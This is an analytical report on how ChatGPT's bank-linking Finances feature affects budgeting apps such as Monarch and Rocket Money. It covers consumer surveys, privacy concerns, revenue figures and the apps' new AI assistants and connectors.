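The 15% comes from PYMNTS, a payments news and research company that has surveyed American consumers every month since September 2025. PYMNTS's *The Money Prompt* uses 31,447 responses from 13 monthly surveys, or about 2,400 a month. The surveys count anyone who used generative AI for money management at least once in the previous 12 months. According to PYMNTS's *Consumers Ask AI Twice*, this group made up 23.1% of consumers in September 2025, 26.7% in May 2026 and 22.5% in September 2026.

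The share of consumers who use ChatGPT for personal finance fell from 17% to 15% after it added bank linking, while Gemini's share rose from 12% to 13% and Claude's from 3% to 4%. PYMNTS concludes that bank linking has not helped ChatGPT. That is true of the number of users, but the figures are weak evidence of whether people like the feature. The last survey was in September, when only paying subscribers could link accounts. Many of those who did already used ChatGPT for personal finance, so linking would not have added them to the total.

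The same caution applies to Claude. Anthropic launched its own finance feature around the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026), so the feature cannot explain a rise that ended in September. By September, Claude had gained only a third-party finance connector. Because PYMNTS rounds these shares, the true increase could be much smaller than one point.

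The monthly totals vary more than they should. The question covers 12 months, so most people who could truthfully answer yes in May could still do so in September, yet the share fell by more than four points. Sampling error explains part of the drop, since a result near 25% from 2,400 people can easily be off by almost two points. Some respondents may also be thinking only of what they did recently.

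PYMNTS also found that, among people who used AI for money management between July and September, 39% compared financial products and 35% created a budget. So only about 8% of all consumers budgeted with AI, and these are the people budgeting apps have most reason to worry about. Product comparison matters more to referral sites such as NerdWallet.

Four in 10 of the people who manage money with AI said it had fully or mostly replaced their previous approach, which could easily have been a search engine or a spreadsheet rather than a budgeting app. The average user did 1.8 kinds of money task with AI, down from 2.1 in late 2025.

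### Why other surveys give such different totals

In other surveys, the share of respondents who use AI for money matters ranges from under a fifth to more than half. These include a Gallup poll that Kemp describes in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, and surveys by Credit One Bank (2026) and PwC (2026). American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* covers a TD Bank survey, and JD Power's *As More U.S. Consumers Struggle with Rising Prices* gives an earlier baseline.

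| Survey | Date | Sample | What respondents had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 20–April 6, 2026 | 5,075 adults aged 21 and over | Sought financial guidance from AI in the past year | 18% of those who sought any guidance |
| PYMNTS | September 2026 | About 2,400 consumers | Used generative AI for money management in the past 12 months | 22.5% |
| Credit One Bank | Published April 2026 | 1,000 adults | Sought financial advice from an AI app or chatbot in the past year | 26% |
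| PwC | Published June 2026 | Consumers | Used generative AI for a financial question in the past year | 45% |
| JD Power | July 2025 | 4,000 consumers | Used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the past three months | 51% |
| TD Bank | February 18–25, 2026 | 2,504 adults | Asked an AI model for financial advice | 55% |

Differences in wording probably explain much of the spread between the surveys. JD Power asked, "have you used an AI tool to get financial advice or information?", which would include looking up a savings rate. Two months later, PYMNTS asked about managing money and found less than half as many people who had used AI for it, even though its question covered a year and JD Power's covered three months.

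Gallup's 18% applies only to American adults who had sought financial guidance. They make up about three-quarters of all adults, so the figure is equivalent to between 13% and 14% of all adults. Gallup drew its sample from a panel designed to represent the whole population, whereas Credit One Bank and TD Bank surveyed people online, and people who answer online surveys may well use AI more than average.

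TD Bank's result needs the most caution because the share rose from 10% to 55% in one year. Use has surely grown, but such a large rise suggests that the survey changed too. Reports also differ on what the survey asked. American Banker describes the 55% as people who asked AI for financial advice, while EMARKETER's *Gen Zers use AI, but do they trust it for banking?* describes them as people who used AI to help make financial decisions.

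### Will people share their bank data?

Credit One Bank asked the survey question closest to whether people would link an account. It found that 31% of respondents were comfortable giving an AI system all their financial data in return for tailored advice, including 41% of men and 25% of women. Those figures imply that the sample had more women than men. With an even split, the total would have been about 33%.

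If 31% of the estimated 40 million Americans who manage money with ChatGPT linked an account, that would be about 12 million people, slightly more than the 10 million members Rocket Money reports. This is only a rough estimate. People who already use ChatGPT for money are probably more comfortable with it than average, which would raise the number, but many people who say they are comfortable will never link an account, which would lower it.

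Trust in AI for financial matters is generally low, though results again depend on the question.

- About three in 10 adults in the Gallup poll had at least some confidence in AI's expertise on managing money, and only 3% had a great deal, according to ABC News' *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (2026). About eight in 10 had at least some confidence in financial advisers.
- In the TD Bank survey, 62% of adults trusted AI as a source of information and 85% trusted their bank, according to EMARKETER's *Banks still beat AI on consumer trust*. Only 18% would trust AI to make financial recommendations independently.
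- Deloitte surveyed almost 2,600 American bank customers, and 72% were concerned about telling generative AI tools about their financial situation.

Several of these surveys come from banks or firms that advise them, and banks benefit from the idea that people trust banks more. Gallup conducted its poll with Edward Jones, which sells financial advice. But the results are mostly consistent.

But people often do things that worry them. Most American consumers have already linked a bank account to a fintech company through Plaid, according to BenefitsPRO (2026), and many of them would presumably tell a survey that they were concerned about sharing financial data. Deloitte also found that 60% of people who had used generative AI trusted its accuracy, compared with 19% of those who had not. Using AI may build trust, or people who trust it may be more likely to try it. If use does build trust,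 people could become more willing to link accounts now that Finances is free.

Most respondents to a 2026 survey by the financial technology company FIS were comfortable with AI watching over their money but not with AI spending it (Randall, 2026, *Most Americans are OK with AI managing their money*). In a survey of 2,026 adults by SEON, which sells fraud prevention software, half were uncomfortable with an AI agent using their card details even for a purchase they had requested (Bacudo, 2026, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*). PYMNTS found that interest in letting AI manage money directly fell from 20% in late 2025 to 16% in July through September 2026.

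This suits Finances, which is read-only, but ChatGPT Wallet may be harder to sell, even though users approve each purchase.

### Privacy objections and OpenAI's replies

Tom's Guide reported that early reactions online were largely negative. One Reddit commenter said the feature sounded like malware. These reactions are weak evidence of what ordinary users think, since people who object to a product have more reason to comment on it. Younker found only one post about Finances on the main ChatGPT forum, and it had four comments. Privacy specialists have raised more detailed objections.

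OpenAI's launch announcement says that conversations about linked accounts follow the same training setting as the user's other chats, although Younker wrote that the company had not explained whether it would train its models on financial data. Users can change the setting under "Data controls". Tom's Guide, comparing four chatbots, called ChatGPT "data-hungry by default" and advised turning training off before sharing anything personal, so the setting is probably on for users who have never checked it.

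OpenAI's answer covers conversations but doesn't separately address synced transactions that never come up in one. A detailed question about spending can bring many transactions into the chat. Turning training off later doesn't undo past training. Information that OpenAI has used for training remains even after a user deletes their account, according to Kaspersky's *Privacy settings in ChatGPT*.

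After a user disconnects Finances, OpenAI and Plaid each have 30 days to delete the user's data, although Plaid may keep some information where the law permits or requires it. Disconnecting does not delete past chats or financial memories. If someone asks how to pay off a $12,000 hospital bill and then disconnects their bank, that conversation remains after OpenAI deletes the synced bank data.

ChatGPT can't use linked accounts in temporary chats, so someone who wants advice based on their bank data has to let it save the conversation, at least until they delete it.

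Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, argued in The Record's *Experts warn of privacy risks* that data from linked accounts can expose a person's habits, vulnerabilities and relationships even without full account numbers. She added that OpenAI's announcement did not rule out using the data for advertising. OpenAI's main reply to such concerns is that users choose what to connect and can remove it at any time.

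People probably reveal more in a chat than they would on a form. A budgeting app may ask for the amount of a loan, but someone talking to ChatGPT is likely to explain who lent the money and why repayment is late. OpenAI encourages this with its sample prompts about family loans and shared rent. A user who asks whether they could afford to live alone might reveal a possible separation months before it showed up in any bank record.

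OpenAI's controls don't remove the risk to partners and children that Rosanna Bellini raised through NYU Tandon, because only the person who linked the account can use them. If someone links a joint account to ChatGPT, their spouse has no setting to disconnect it, even if the spouse's salary and medical payments pass through that account.

A thief can't move money through Finances because its access is read-only. But Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer at Noma Security, told The Record that someone who took over a ChatGPT account could get a combined picture of its owner's balances, debts, goals and spending. That would be useful for a convincing scam. Kelley recommended using OpenAI's multi-factor authentication, logging out of other sessions, and deleting chats and memories once they are no longer useful.

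OpenAI does not say in its launch announcement or on its help page which American financial privacy law, if any, covers bank data once ChatGPT has it. Shetty complained that ChatGPT lacks a professional adviser's obligations to protect clients' privacy and act in their interests. Users can read OpenAI's promises about their data, but they can't as easily tell what the company would be legally required to do if it changed those promises.

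### Does a budgeting app require less trust?

Linking a bank to Monarch through Plaid requires much the same trust in the connection as linking it to ChatGPT. A thief who broke into a Monarch account could also learn a lot about its owner's finances.

The bigger difference is that many people have already asked ChatGPT about their health, work or relationships, and a linked account adds their spending to that history. A stolen password could then expose all of it. Monarch mostly holds financial information, so a break-in would usually reveal less about the rest of a person's life.

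Monarch depends on subscriptions, so it has less reason than Credit Karma to use customers' account data for anything beyond the service itself. Someone who already lets Credit Karma choose card offers based on their accounts may not see linking them to ChatGPT as much of a change.

A household that already uses Monarch gives a second company a copy of the same data if it tries Finances. Canceling Monarch may not delete Monarch's copy, and disconnecting ChatGPT does not affect Plaid connections to other apps. Users can review those connections on Plaid's own site, Plaid Portal, and may find that an app they stopped using years ago still has access.

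## Did budgeting apps lose customers or revenue?

Monarch and Rocket Money, two of the best-known budgeting apps, show no sign of lost revenue so far. Monarch's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its active subscriptions, grew about as fast in the first nine months of 2026 as it did in 2025. Subscription revenue at Rocket Companies, Rocket Money's parent, was 23% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But both sets of figures end before October 2, when OpenAI began offering Finances to free users, so they can't show how either app has done against a free rival.

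### Monarch's growth

Sacra estimates that Monarch's annual recurring revenue doubled during 2025 and reached $100 million in September 2026. Monarch (2026) announced the $100 million figure on October 1, the day before the free rollout began.

| Date | ARR | Growth since the previous figure | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $30 million | | |
| End of 2025 | $60 million | 100% in a year | 100% |
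| September 2026 | $100 million | 67% in about nine months | About 98% |

The last column shows growth over twelve months so that the two periods can be compared. Monarch's ARR grew 1.67-fold in nine months, which is equivalent to 1.98-fold in twelve. If ARR had kept doubling every year, it would have been about $101 million at the end of September. Four and a half months after OpenAI launched Finances, Monarch's ARR was therefore almost exactly what it would have been at its earlier growth rate.

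That is good evidence against a collapse but much weaker evidence against a slowdown, because there is no ARR figure for May. Monarch could have grown very quickly until the launch and then slowed, or grown slowly and then sped up, and still reached $100 million in September. The table uses three hypothetical figures for mid-May ARR.

| ARR in mid-May, if it was | Yearly growth rate before the launch | Yearly growth rate after the launch |
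|---|---|---|
| $70 million | 51% | 159% |
| $78 million | 101% | 94% |
| $85 million | 153% | 54% |

The middle row is the simplest reading, but the bottom row is also plausible. Many people start budgeting in January, and Monarch's *What's New* (2026) lists two large additions in the month before the launch, a forecasting tool on April 13 and the more expensive Plus plan on April 20. Either could have brought in a burst of money just before Finances launched.

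The starting point is also uncertain because the $60 million is an outside estimate, while the $100 million comes from the company. The yearly growth rate in 2026 was about 61% if ARR at the end of 2025 was $70 million, and about 152% if it was $50 million. The lower rate would be a clear slowdown from 2025 if the 2024 estimate is right. Sacra's September figure probably doesn't independently confirm the $100 million, since its profile of Monarch also covers events in October and may repeat the announcement.

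Sacra's subscriber count doesn't help much either. Monarch had more than 500,000 paying subscribers by March 2026, but the real number was probably well above that, so comparing 500,000 with a later count would exaggerate Monarch's growth. At $99.99 a year, 500,000 subscribers would bring in only $50 million, less than the ARR Sacra estimates for three months earlier. If ARR grew steadily, it would have been about $71 million by the end of March, or $143 for each of 500,000 subscribers. More than half of them would have to be paying the monthly rate to produce that average, and Monarch steers people toward annual plans.

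### What the $100 million could hide

Part of the increase may have come from existing customers paying more. A Core subscriber who moves to the Plus plan adds about $99 a year to ARR without adding a customer. If 60,000 people upgraded, they would account for almost $6 million of the $40 million that Monarch gained in 2026, and yearly growth without them would still be about 82%. Upgrades can't explain most of the increase, because it would take about 400,000 of them to add $40 million.

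Annual billing is a bigger problem, because it delays both cancellations and any effect on ARR. If 5% of Monarch's subscribers had decided to leave in late June, when Finances reached Plus users, about a quarter of them would have come up for renewal by the end of September, and Monarch would have lost only about $1 million of ARR. That loss wouldn't show in a rounded figure like $100 million, even though subscribers worth another $3 million would also have decided to leave.

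Renewals may also be concentrated in the winter. Monarch began gaining new users twice as fast immediately after Intuit announced in November 2023 that it would close Mint, and its subscriber base grew twentyfold over the following year, according to Sacra. Mint users who bought annual plans between the announcement and the closure would renew between November and March, as would people who subscribed as a New Year's resolution. When Monarch announced its $100 million, many of these customers had not faced a renewal since Finances launched. They are now deciding whether to pay for another year when a free alternative is available.

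Monarch had money to spend on advertising, having raised $75 million in May 2025, according to *Announcing Monarch's $75M Series B financing* (Agostino, 2025). But at the $600 per customer that some consumer finance apps were paying, 400,000 new subscribers would have cost $240 million, and Monarch has raised only about $95 million in total. Unless its advertising cost much less than that, most of the new subscribers must have come through cheaper channels, such as word of mouth. This suggests that demand for the app was still strong, at least while Finances cost money.

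Monarch's 2025 funding round valued it at $850 million, a year before Finances existed, so the valuation can't reflect competition from it. That was between 14 and 28 times ARR, depending on how much of its 2025 growth Monarch had already achieved. The same valuation today would be 8.5 times ARR. If Monarch raised money at or below $850 million now, that would suggest investors had become less optimistic, although a general fall in technology valuations could also explain it.

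### Rocket Money's revenue

Rocket Money's figures are more useful than Monarch's in one way, because its parent is a listed company that reports every quarter, whether the news is good or bad. But Rocket Money is a small part of the parent, and Rocket Companies (2026) includes the app's subscriptions in a category called "All Other", along with the property broker Redfin and a personal loans business.

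*Revenue* (opencapital.sh) lists Rocket Companies' subscription revenue separately, and *Rocket Companies RKT Q2 2026 earnings* (opencapital.sh, 2026) adds the quarter in which Finances launched. Almost all of this revenue probably comes from Rocket Money, the only business that Rocket Companies describes as earning subscription revenue.

| Quarter | Subscription revenue | Change from the previous quarter | Change from a year earlier |
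|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $86.9 million | 2.8% | 33% |
| July–September 2025 | $88.3 million | 1.6% | 34% |
| October–December 2025 | $91.3 million | 3.5% | 22% |
| January–March 2026 | $103.0 million | 12.8% | 22% |
| April–June 2026 | $107.0 million | 3.9% | 23% |

Revenue grew 3.9% in the spring quarter of 2026, slightly faster than the 2.8% of a year earlier. Growth had slowed from the previous quarter in both years, from 12.8% in 2026 and from 13.0% in 2025. The lasting slowdown, from about 33% a year to about 22%, came in late 2025, before ChatGPT could link to a bank account, so comparing only 2025 with 2026 could wrongly suggest that OpenAI caused it.

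The second-quarter figures are hardly a test of competition from ChatGPT, however, and are best treated as a baseline for later quarters. Finances was available for 47 of the quarter's 91 days, and for most of that time only to people paying at least $100 a month. ChatGPT Plus subscribers had it for six days at most. Even if 5% of Rocket Money's paying customers had left on June 25, its revenue for the quarter would have been only about $350,000, or 0.3%, lower.

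July to September is more informative, since Plus users had access throughout. InTickers' *Rocket Companies, Inc. (RKT) Stock Analysis* puts revenue for the whole "All Other" category at about $482 million in that quarter, down from $510 million in the previous one. The fall can't be attributed to Rocket Money, because the category also includes Redfin, whose income rises and falls with home sales. Between the first and second quarters, for example, brokerage revenue alone rose from $138 million to $197 million. The third-quarter total therefore wouldn't reveal a rise or fall of several million dollars at Rocket Money.

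Revenue can also hold steady while an app loses customers. If Rocket Money's subscribers paid an average of $10 a month, it would need about 3.6 million of them to bring in its $107 million a quarter. At $12 a month, it would need about 3.0 million. Raising the average price from $10 to $12 could therefore make up for losing about 600,000 subscribers.

### The apps and start-ups not covered by these figures

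Monarch and Rocket Money don't represent the whole market. The table lists four other major apps and some reasons their results might differ. "Not examined" means the question remains open, though the companies may have published relevant information.

| App | Customers and revenue since May 15 | Why its results might differ from Monarch's |
|---|---|---|
| YNAB | Not examined | Its customers chose a demanding method, with workshops and paid coaches to support it, so they may be slower to leave |
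| Copilot Money | Not examined | Sacra describes its typical customers as affluent Apple users, who may be more likely to have had a paid ChatGPT plan early |
| Quicken Simplifi | Not examined | Its low price may attract people who would readily switch to something free |
| Empower | Not examined | Its dashboard is already free, so a loss would appear as fewer wealth management clients |

Copilot Money would be particularly useful to check because Finances first reached iPhone users on expensive plans. If ChatGPT took customers from budgeting apps over the summer, affluent iPhone owners would likely be among them.

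App downloads, layoffs, closures and funding for small AI finance start-ups are also unexamined. Each would need careful interpretation. Download estimates, for example, count installations rather than payments, so someone who installs Monarch for a free trial counts as much as someone who stays for five years. A fall in downloads after October 2 would still be worth knowing about.

Investors and founders often negotiate for months before announcing a funding round, so a round announced in June 2026 may reflect a decision made before anyone outside OpenAI knew about Finances. Rounds announced in the winter would be a better guide to the feature's effect on investment. Start-ups also often fail for reasons unrelated to a large competitor, so the number of closures since May means little unless it is compared with the same months of earlier years.

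### What would show that ChatGPT is taking customers?

If Finances is displacing budgeting apps, the apps should see fewer new sign-ups, more cancellations or pressure to cut prices. Each of these also happens for other reasons, so any change has to be compared with what would have happened without Finances.

Any effect should appear first in new sign-ups. These are best compared with the same month a year earlier, since January is probably always busier than November. Monarch was growing so quickly that it could report record sign-ups and still have lost potential customers. If its sign-ups would normally have doubled from last January to this one but rose only 30%, it would have gained 35% fewer customers than expected.

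The most useful measure of cancellations is the share of customers who renew when their annual plan ends. Some Monarch customers start with an introductory discount and see their price double at the first renewal, so many of them would presumably leave whether or not ChatGPT had a dashboard. The fair comparison is with customers who faced the same increase a year earlier. Suppose 100,000 discounted customers come up for renewal in January and 63% stay, compared with 70% of a similar group the previous January. The difference is 7,000 households, worth about $700,000 a year at full price.

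Monarch could also ask customers why they are canceling, which would help separate those who switched to ChatGPT from those who stopped budgeting. But people often pick the first plausible reason on an exit survey, so a customer who hadn't opened Monarch for six months might still name ChatGPT.

Price cuts are easier for outsiders to see. Monarch has not cut the price of its main plan. Quicken's current promotion takes 43% off Simplifi's normal annual rate, but software companies run promotions every year, particularly around Thanksgiving and New Year. The discount would be evidence of pressure only if it were deeper or longer than Quicken's earlier offers. A company under pressure might also keep its price the same and extend its free trial or make paid features free.

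Comparing Monarch's American and Canadian sign-ups would be a better test than any of these. Monarch sells its app in both countries at the same price in US dollars, but Canadians can't use Finances. If sign-ups fell by 12% among Americans after October 2 and by 4% among Canadians, the 4% would reflect factors affecting both countries, such as a weaker economy or less advertising. The remaining eight percentage points would be a reasonable first estimate of the effect of Finances. The test isn't perfect, because Monarch presumably has far fewer Canadian customers and changes in the exchange rate alter what they pay. Monarch must already have the data and could run the comparison in an afternoon.

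ChatGPT's effect can be measured separately only for a short period, because Anthropic's finance feature followed OpenAI's free rollout by about four weeks. From November on, an American who cancels Monarch may be switching to Claude rather than ChatGPT. Even a well-designed comparison would then measure the effect of AI assistants in general, which may matter more to Monarch, but not the effect of ChatGPT alone.

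### Could Monarch's growth hide losses at smaller apps?

People who judge the market by company announcements will overestimate how many budgeting apps are doing well, because private companies choose which figures to publish. Monarch, which is private, announced its annual recurring revenue (ARR) when it passed a round number. A small private app whose revenue had fallen by a third would have little reason to announce it. The Rocket Money figures don't have this problem, but they come from a business backed by a large mortgage lender.

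Smaller apps may also be more vulnerable than Monarch, which has shared accounts for couples, tools for tracking employee stock options, and a sales channel through financial advisers. A start-up whose main product is an AI assistant that answers questions about linked bank accounts has much less to set it apart from Finances. It also lacks Monarch's base of annual subscribers, who would keep bringing in money for months after new sign-ups stopped.

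Losses at such companies would barely change the totals. In a hypothetical group of 20 small apps, each has 20,000 subscribers paying $100 a year. If half of the apps lost 30% of their subscribers, their combined loss would be 60,000 subscribers and $6 million a year. That would be disastrous for those ten companies, but Monarch added almost seven times as much annual recurring revenue in nine months.

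Some of Monarch's growth could even come from smaller competitors' customers. Monarch owes much of its size to the closure of Mint, and would be an obvious destination again if smaller apps shut down. ChatGPT could therefore be hurting budgeting apps as a group while Monarch's ARR rises. But Monarch's figures are also consistent with small apps doing well because OpenAI has introduced millions of people to linking their accounts.

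Acquisitions alone don't show whether budgeting apps lost customers or revenue. OpenAI acquired the team behind Hiro a month before launching Finances, and Monarch announced in October that it had bought MBI, formerly the consumer banking start-up HMBradley. A start-up may sell because it is running out of money or because it has received a very good offer, and announcements usually read the same in either case. The price would help distinguish the two, particularly if it were lower than the amount investors had put in.

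A more reliable method would be to list every budgeting app on sale in April 2026, including obscure ones, and check a year later which had closed, been sold, cut staff or stopped releasing updates. The same check on apps on sale in April 2025 would show how many had the same outcomes in a year without competition from Finances.

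## How did budgeting apps change their products?

As AI assistants have spread, budgeting apps have changed mainly by building their own assistants, carrying out financial chores for users, and letting ChatGPT and Claude read the records they keep. Not all of this was a reaction to OpenAI, since Monarch launched its assistant in December 2025, five months before anyone could link a bank account to ChatGPT.

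### Assistants inside the apps

Monarch's assistant uses the subscriber's linked accounts to answer questions, much as ChatGPT does in Finances. A subscriber can ask how this month's restaurant spending compares with last month's, or how their net worth has changed over six months. Monarch made the assistant faster on September 29, according to Releasebot's *Monarch Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's announcements.

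On November 2, Monarch added suggestions for saving money that appear without the user asking. The assistant looks for things like a subscription that charged the user twice, savings that could earn more elsewhere, or a mortgage rate worth reconsidering, and estimates how much the user could save. The feature is still in beta.

Unprompted suggestions are useful because people don't ask about problems they haven't noticed. Someone with $20,000 in an account paying 0.5% interest would earn $600 more a year at 3.5%, but may never think to ask ChatGPT about switching accounts. Since Monarch takes no referral fees, it has less reason than Credit Karma to recommend a switch that barely helps the user.

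Copilot Money launched its own Money Assistant in November. It flags unexpected charges, spots refunds and follows standing instructions, such as tagging all of next week's transactions "Vacation". So far it is available only on the iPhone. These details come from an advertisement Copilot Money placed on MacStories, an Apple news site.

When a new user links their bank accounts, the Money Assistant also builds a budget from their past income and spending. This should help Copilot Money win customers who might otherwise choose ChatGPT because it is easier to start with. But a budget based on past spending can preserve old habits. The assistant recommends changes to the budget as spending changes, which could make overspending look normal if it often recommends higher limits.

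### Better records and forecasts

From June through August, Monarch rebuilt its savings goals, brought its reports to phones and improved its handling of receipts. These were the main features it announced in that period, and they had little to do with chat.

Monarch's receipt feature gives it information that a bank connection usually can't provide. Since July, users have been able to forward emailed receipts to Monarch, which matches each one to its transaction and can split the purchase into categories. A $180 Costco order might become $110 of groceries, $40 of household supplies and a $30 phone charger. ChatGPT would normally get only the $180 charge through Plaid, unless the user told it what they had bought.

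Monarch also worked on planning, which is ChatGPT's greatest strength. In June, Monarch began letting users save as many versions of a financial forecast as they liked, such as one in which they work part-time. In July, it began letting subscribers to its more expensive Plus plan compare two forecasts on one chart. Users can still ask ChatGPT a wider range of questions, but Monarch's forecasts are easier to return to and adjust a year later.

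Users put work into their transaction records. In August, Monarch fixed a fault that erased some users' changes to pending transactions, and said the fix preserved more than 11,000 edits a day.

### Rowan cancels subscriptions by text message

Rocket Money went further than Monarch or Copilot Money by selling an assistant that can act outside the app. On August 25, it launched Rowan, which it developed with Anthropic. Rowan monitors customers' accounts, texts them when it finds a possible saving, and starts working on it when they reply.

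In an example from Rocket Companies (2026), a customer signs up for a free month of streaming but doesn't use it. Three weeks later, Rowan texts to ask whether they want to keep the service. If they reply "cancel", Rowan contacts the streaming company, cancels the trial and confirms the cancellation. Rocket Money's staff check some of Rowan's work, but the company doesn't say which tasks.

Rocket Money's Rowan finds new trials through the customer's email, according to *What is Rowan by Rocket Money* (Devereux, 2026). Bank records alone often wouldn't reveal a trial, because there may be no charge until it ends. A customer who wants this service therefore has to let Rocket Money see their email as well as their spending.

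Rowan can also ask companies for refunds, such as for airplane wifi that didn't work, and try to negotiate a bill back down after a price rise. It can set up savings transfers too. In another of Rocket's examples, a customer tells Rowan to round up every coffee purchase to the next dollar and save the difference. If the difference averaged 50 cents and the customer bought 20 coffees a month, this would save $10 a month, which is less than Rowan's monthly price.

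Rowan comes with a new plan, Premium+, which costs $15 a month and removes the fee for bill negotiation. Canceling one forgotten $15-a-month subscription would cover the price. But most people have only a few forgotten subscriptions, so Rowan may find much less to cancel in its second year than in its first.

Rocket Money promises on its product page, *Put your money at ease, with Rowan*, that nothing involving a customer's money happens without their approval. Customers probably approve the coffee rule once rather than each transfer, because the transfers then happen automatically. A customer who forgets about the rule could still be surprised by a transfer when their checking balance is low.

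The help page is more cautious than the launch announcement. Rocket Money's *What is Rowan?* says Rowan "may be able to start" cancellations and negotiations that are eligible. It also lists several restrictions:

- Only the main user on a Premium+ membership can use Rowan, so a partner sharing the membership can't.
- The customer needs a US mobile number and RCS, a newer standard for text messages.
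- Rowan doesn't work on Spectrum Mobile or Xfinity Mobile, or on Google Fi with an iPhone.

Rocket Money first released Rowan to selected subscribers and plans a wider release later in 2026. The company has not published a success rate for cancellations or refunds, which would be the best evidence of whether Rowan is worth $15.

PYMNTS's *This AI Agent Ends Subscriptions Without a Phone Call* (2026) argues that Rowan's real test is whether customers will trust it to move their money into savings. This seems right, since such a transfer could cause an overdraft, which is usually harder to reverse than a mistaken cancellation. PYMNTS's surveys also showed falling interest in letting AI manage money directly.

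eMarketer's *Rocket Money launches an Anthropic-powered virtual assistant* points out that few consumers have ever cared much about personal finance tools. Rowan could appeal to people who would never check a budget but would reply to a text.

Rocket Money now depends on a company that competes for some of the same customers. Anthropic's models power Rocket Money's Rowan, but Anthropic launched its own personal finance feature about two months after Rowan. That feature competes more directly with Rocket Money's dashboard than with its cancellation service.

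### Why Monarch bought a banking start-up

The team from MBI, formerly HMBradley, will form a group called Monarch Labs to expand Monarch's products and services, according to the jobs site Simplify's summary of the October 1 announcement.

Monarch may want to help customers move money as well as track it, though the summary doesn't mention transfers or accounts. A team with banking experience could build a savings account, or transfer money automatically when a user sets a savings goal.

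Monarch currently tells customers who worry about security that it "can't move your money", in *Welcome to modern money management*. It could no longer say this if it added transfers, and someone who broke into a customer's account might be able to steal money as well as information. Monarch could reduce that risk by making transfers optional, or by allowing them only between accounts the customer owns.

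### How Monarch's connector works

Monarch also lets customers use their Monarch data in other companies' AI tools through an MCP connector. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol, which lets an AI assistant read, and sometimes change, data held in another app. Monarch tested a version earlier in 2026, paused it, and reopened it on October 21. It did not give a reason for the pause in its later announcement. Monarch officially supports ChatGPT, Claude, the coding tool Cursor, and Gemini CLI, a version of Google's assistant that runs in a command window.

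Monarch's *Connect Your AI Tools to Your Finances* describes the connection that lets a subscriber ask ChatGPT, for example, how much they spent on restaurants last month.

1. The subscriber adds Monarch's server address to ChatGPT as a custom connector. This works only on the web and requires a paid ChatGPT plan, such as Plus.
2. Monarch opens a sign-in page in the browser. The subscriber agrees to some reporting to data providers, then chooses read-only access or permission to read and write. ChatGPT never receives the Monarch password.
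3. The subscriber asks the question, and ChatGPT requests the relevant transactions from Monarch.
4. Monarch returns the results of that request rather than a copy of the whole account. If any of the data came from Plaid, Monarch tells Plaid which app used it and when, along with a user ID, but not what the transactions were.
5. ChatGPT works out the total and answers. OpenAI's policies and the subscriber's ChatGPT settings now apply to the data it received. Monarch keeps neither the question nor the answer.

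With write permission, the subscriber could tell ChatGPT to move every Uber ride into a "Rideshare" category and tag it "Work". This could save an hour of clicking, but Monarch can't undo the changes. If ChatGPT also relabeled 60 Uber Eats orders by mistake, the subscriber would have to find and correct them. Monarch recommends asking for a preview before any large change. Some AI tools ask for confirmation before every change, while others let users turn confirmation off.

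Monarch customers can see when an AI tool was last active and can cut off its access, but they don't get a log of what it requested or received. They also can't limit the tool to certain accounts or dates, so a subscriber who wants ChatGPT's help with a grocery budget also gives it permission to read their investment data.

The connector's biggest practical problem is missing data. Monarch gets some accounts through the data aggregator Finicity and hasn't yet agreed terms for sharing that data with AI tools. If a subscriber spent $410 at restaurants on a card connected through Plaid and $210 on one connected through Finicity, Monarch's own report would show $620, but ChatGPT would receive only the $410 and could easily present it as the total. The gap may particularly affect Fidelity brokerage accounts, so ChatGPT's answer to a question about net worth could be off by much more.

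Some users can avoid this by switching the account to Plaid or MX. Since September 29, switching has taken only a few steps, and it keeps the account's history. Monarch warns that the new connection may provide different data, so switching just to use the connector isn't always worthwhile.

PocketSmith, another budgeting app, is less cautious about permissions. Its *MCP Server* recommends full access for most people. Users can add full access in one click from the ChatGPT or Claude directory, but read-only access takes several more steps. PocketSmith always requires approval before an assistant deletes anything, but making read-only access the easier option would be safer.

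### What Monarch gains and loses from the connector

The connector gives people who like ChatGPT a reason to keep paying for Monarch, because ChatGPT can answer their questions using the categories, goals and transaction history they already keep in Monarch. Monarch also limits how much members can use the connector each week. The limit is much higher for Plus members than for Core members, so a heavy ChatGPT user may upgrade.

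The connector also lets subscribers share less data with OpenAI. With Finances, OpenAI keeps a synced copy of the linked accounts, but with the connector it receives only the data that each request returns. This difference shrinks with heavy use. One Monarch user compared the benefits of 20 credit cards with their own purchases, and a request like that could send much of someone's spending history to the AI company.

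The main drawback for Monarch is that customers discuss their finances with ChatGPT instead. If a couple plans a car purchase in ChatGPT, Monarch doesn't learn what they asked and has fewer chances to show them its own forecasting tool. After a year, they may think of ChatGPT as their financial adviser and Monarch as a $99.99 database. Monarch would still pay to fetch and organize their data, but OpenAI would get the credit for the advice.

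That makes it easier for OpenAI to replace Monarch later. If ChatGPT added fixed categorization rules, shared household accounts and a way to import old transactions, the couple could leave Monarch and keep asking their questions in the same place. Anthropic is in a similar position. It promises no ads and no training on financial conversations in its own finance feature, according to PYMNTS.

Refusing to connect to ChatGPT probably wouldn't protect Monarch for long, since users could already export their transactions and paste them in. The connector makes sense for keeping current subscribers but does less to win new ones, because free ChatGPT users can link their banks to Finances without paying, but would need to pay for both Monarch and ChatGPT to use the connector. Monarch lists no paid-plan requirement for Claude, so connecting to Claude instead may be cheaper.

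### Were these changes a response to ChatGPT?

Some can't have been, because they came first. For most of the others, the public evidence doesn't show when the work began.

| Change | Date announced | Evidence of earlier plans |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch's assistant | December 2025 | Launched before Finances |
| Monarch's forecasting tool and Plus plan | April 2026 | Launched before Finances |
| Edward Jones's investment in Quicken | June 25, 2026 | No start date given |
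| Rocket Money's Rowan | August 25, 2026 | No start date given |
| Monarch's purchase of MBI | October 1, 2026 | Monarch planned to broaden its services in May 2025 |
| Return of Monarch's connector | October 21, 2026 | Earlier version tested in 2026, month not given |
| Monarch's savings suggestions | November 2, 2026 | Build on the 2025 assistant |
| Copilot Money's Money Assistant | November 2026 | No start date given |

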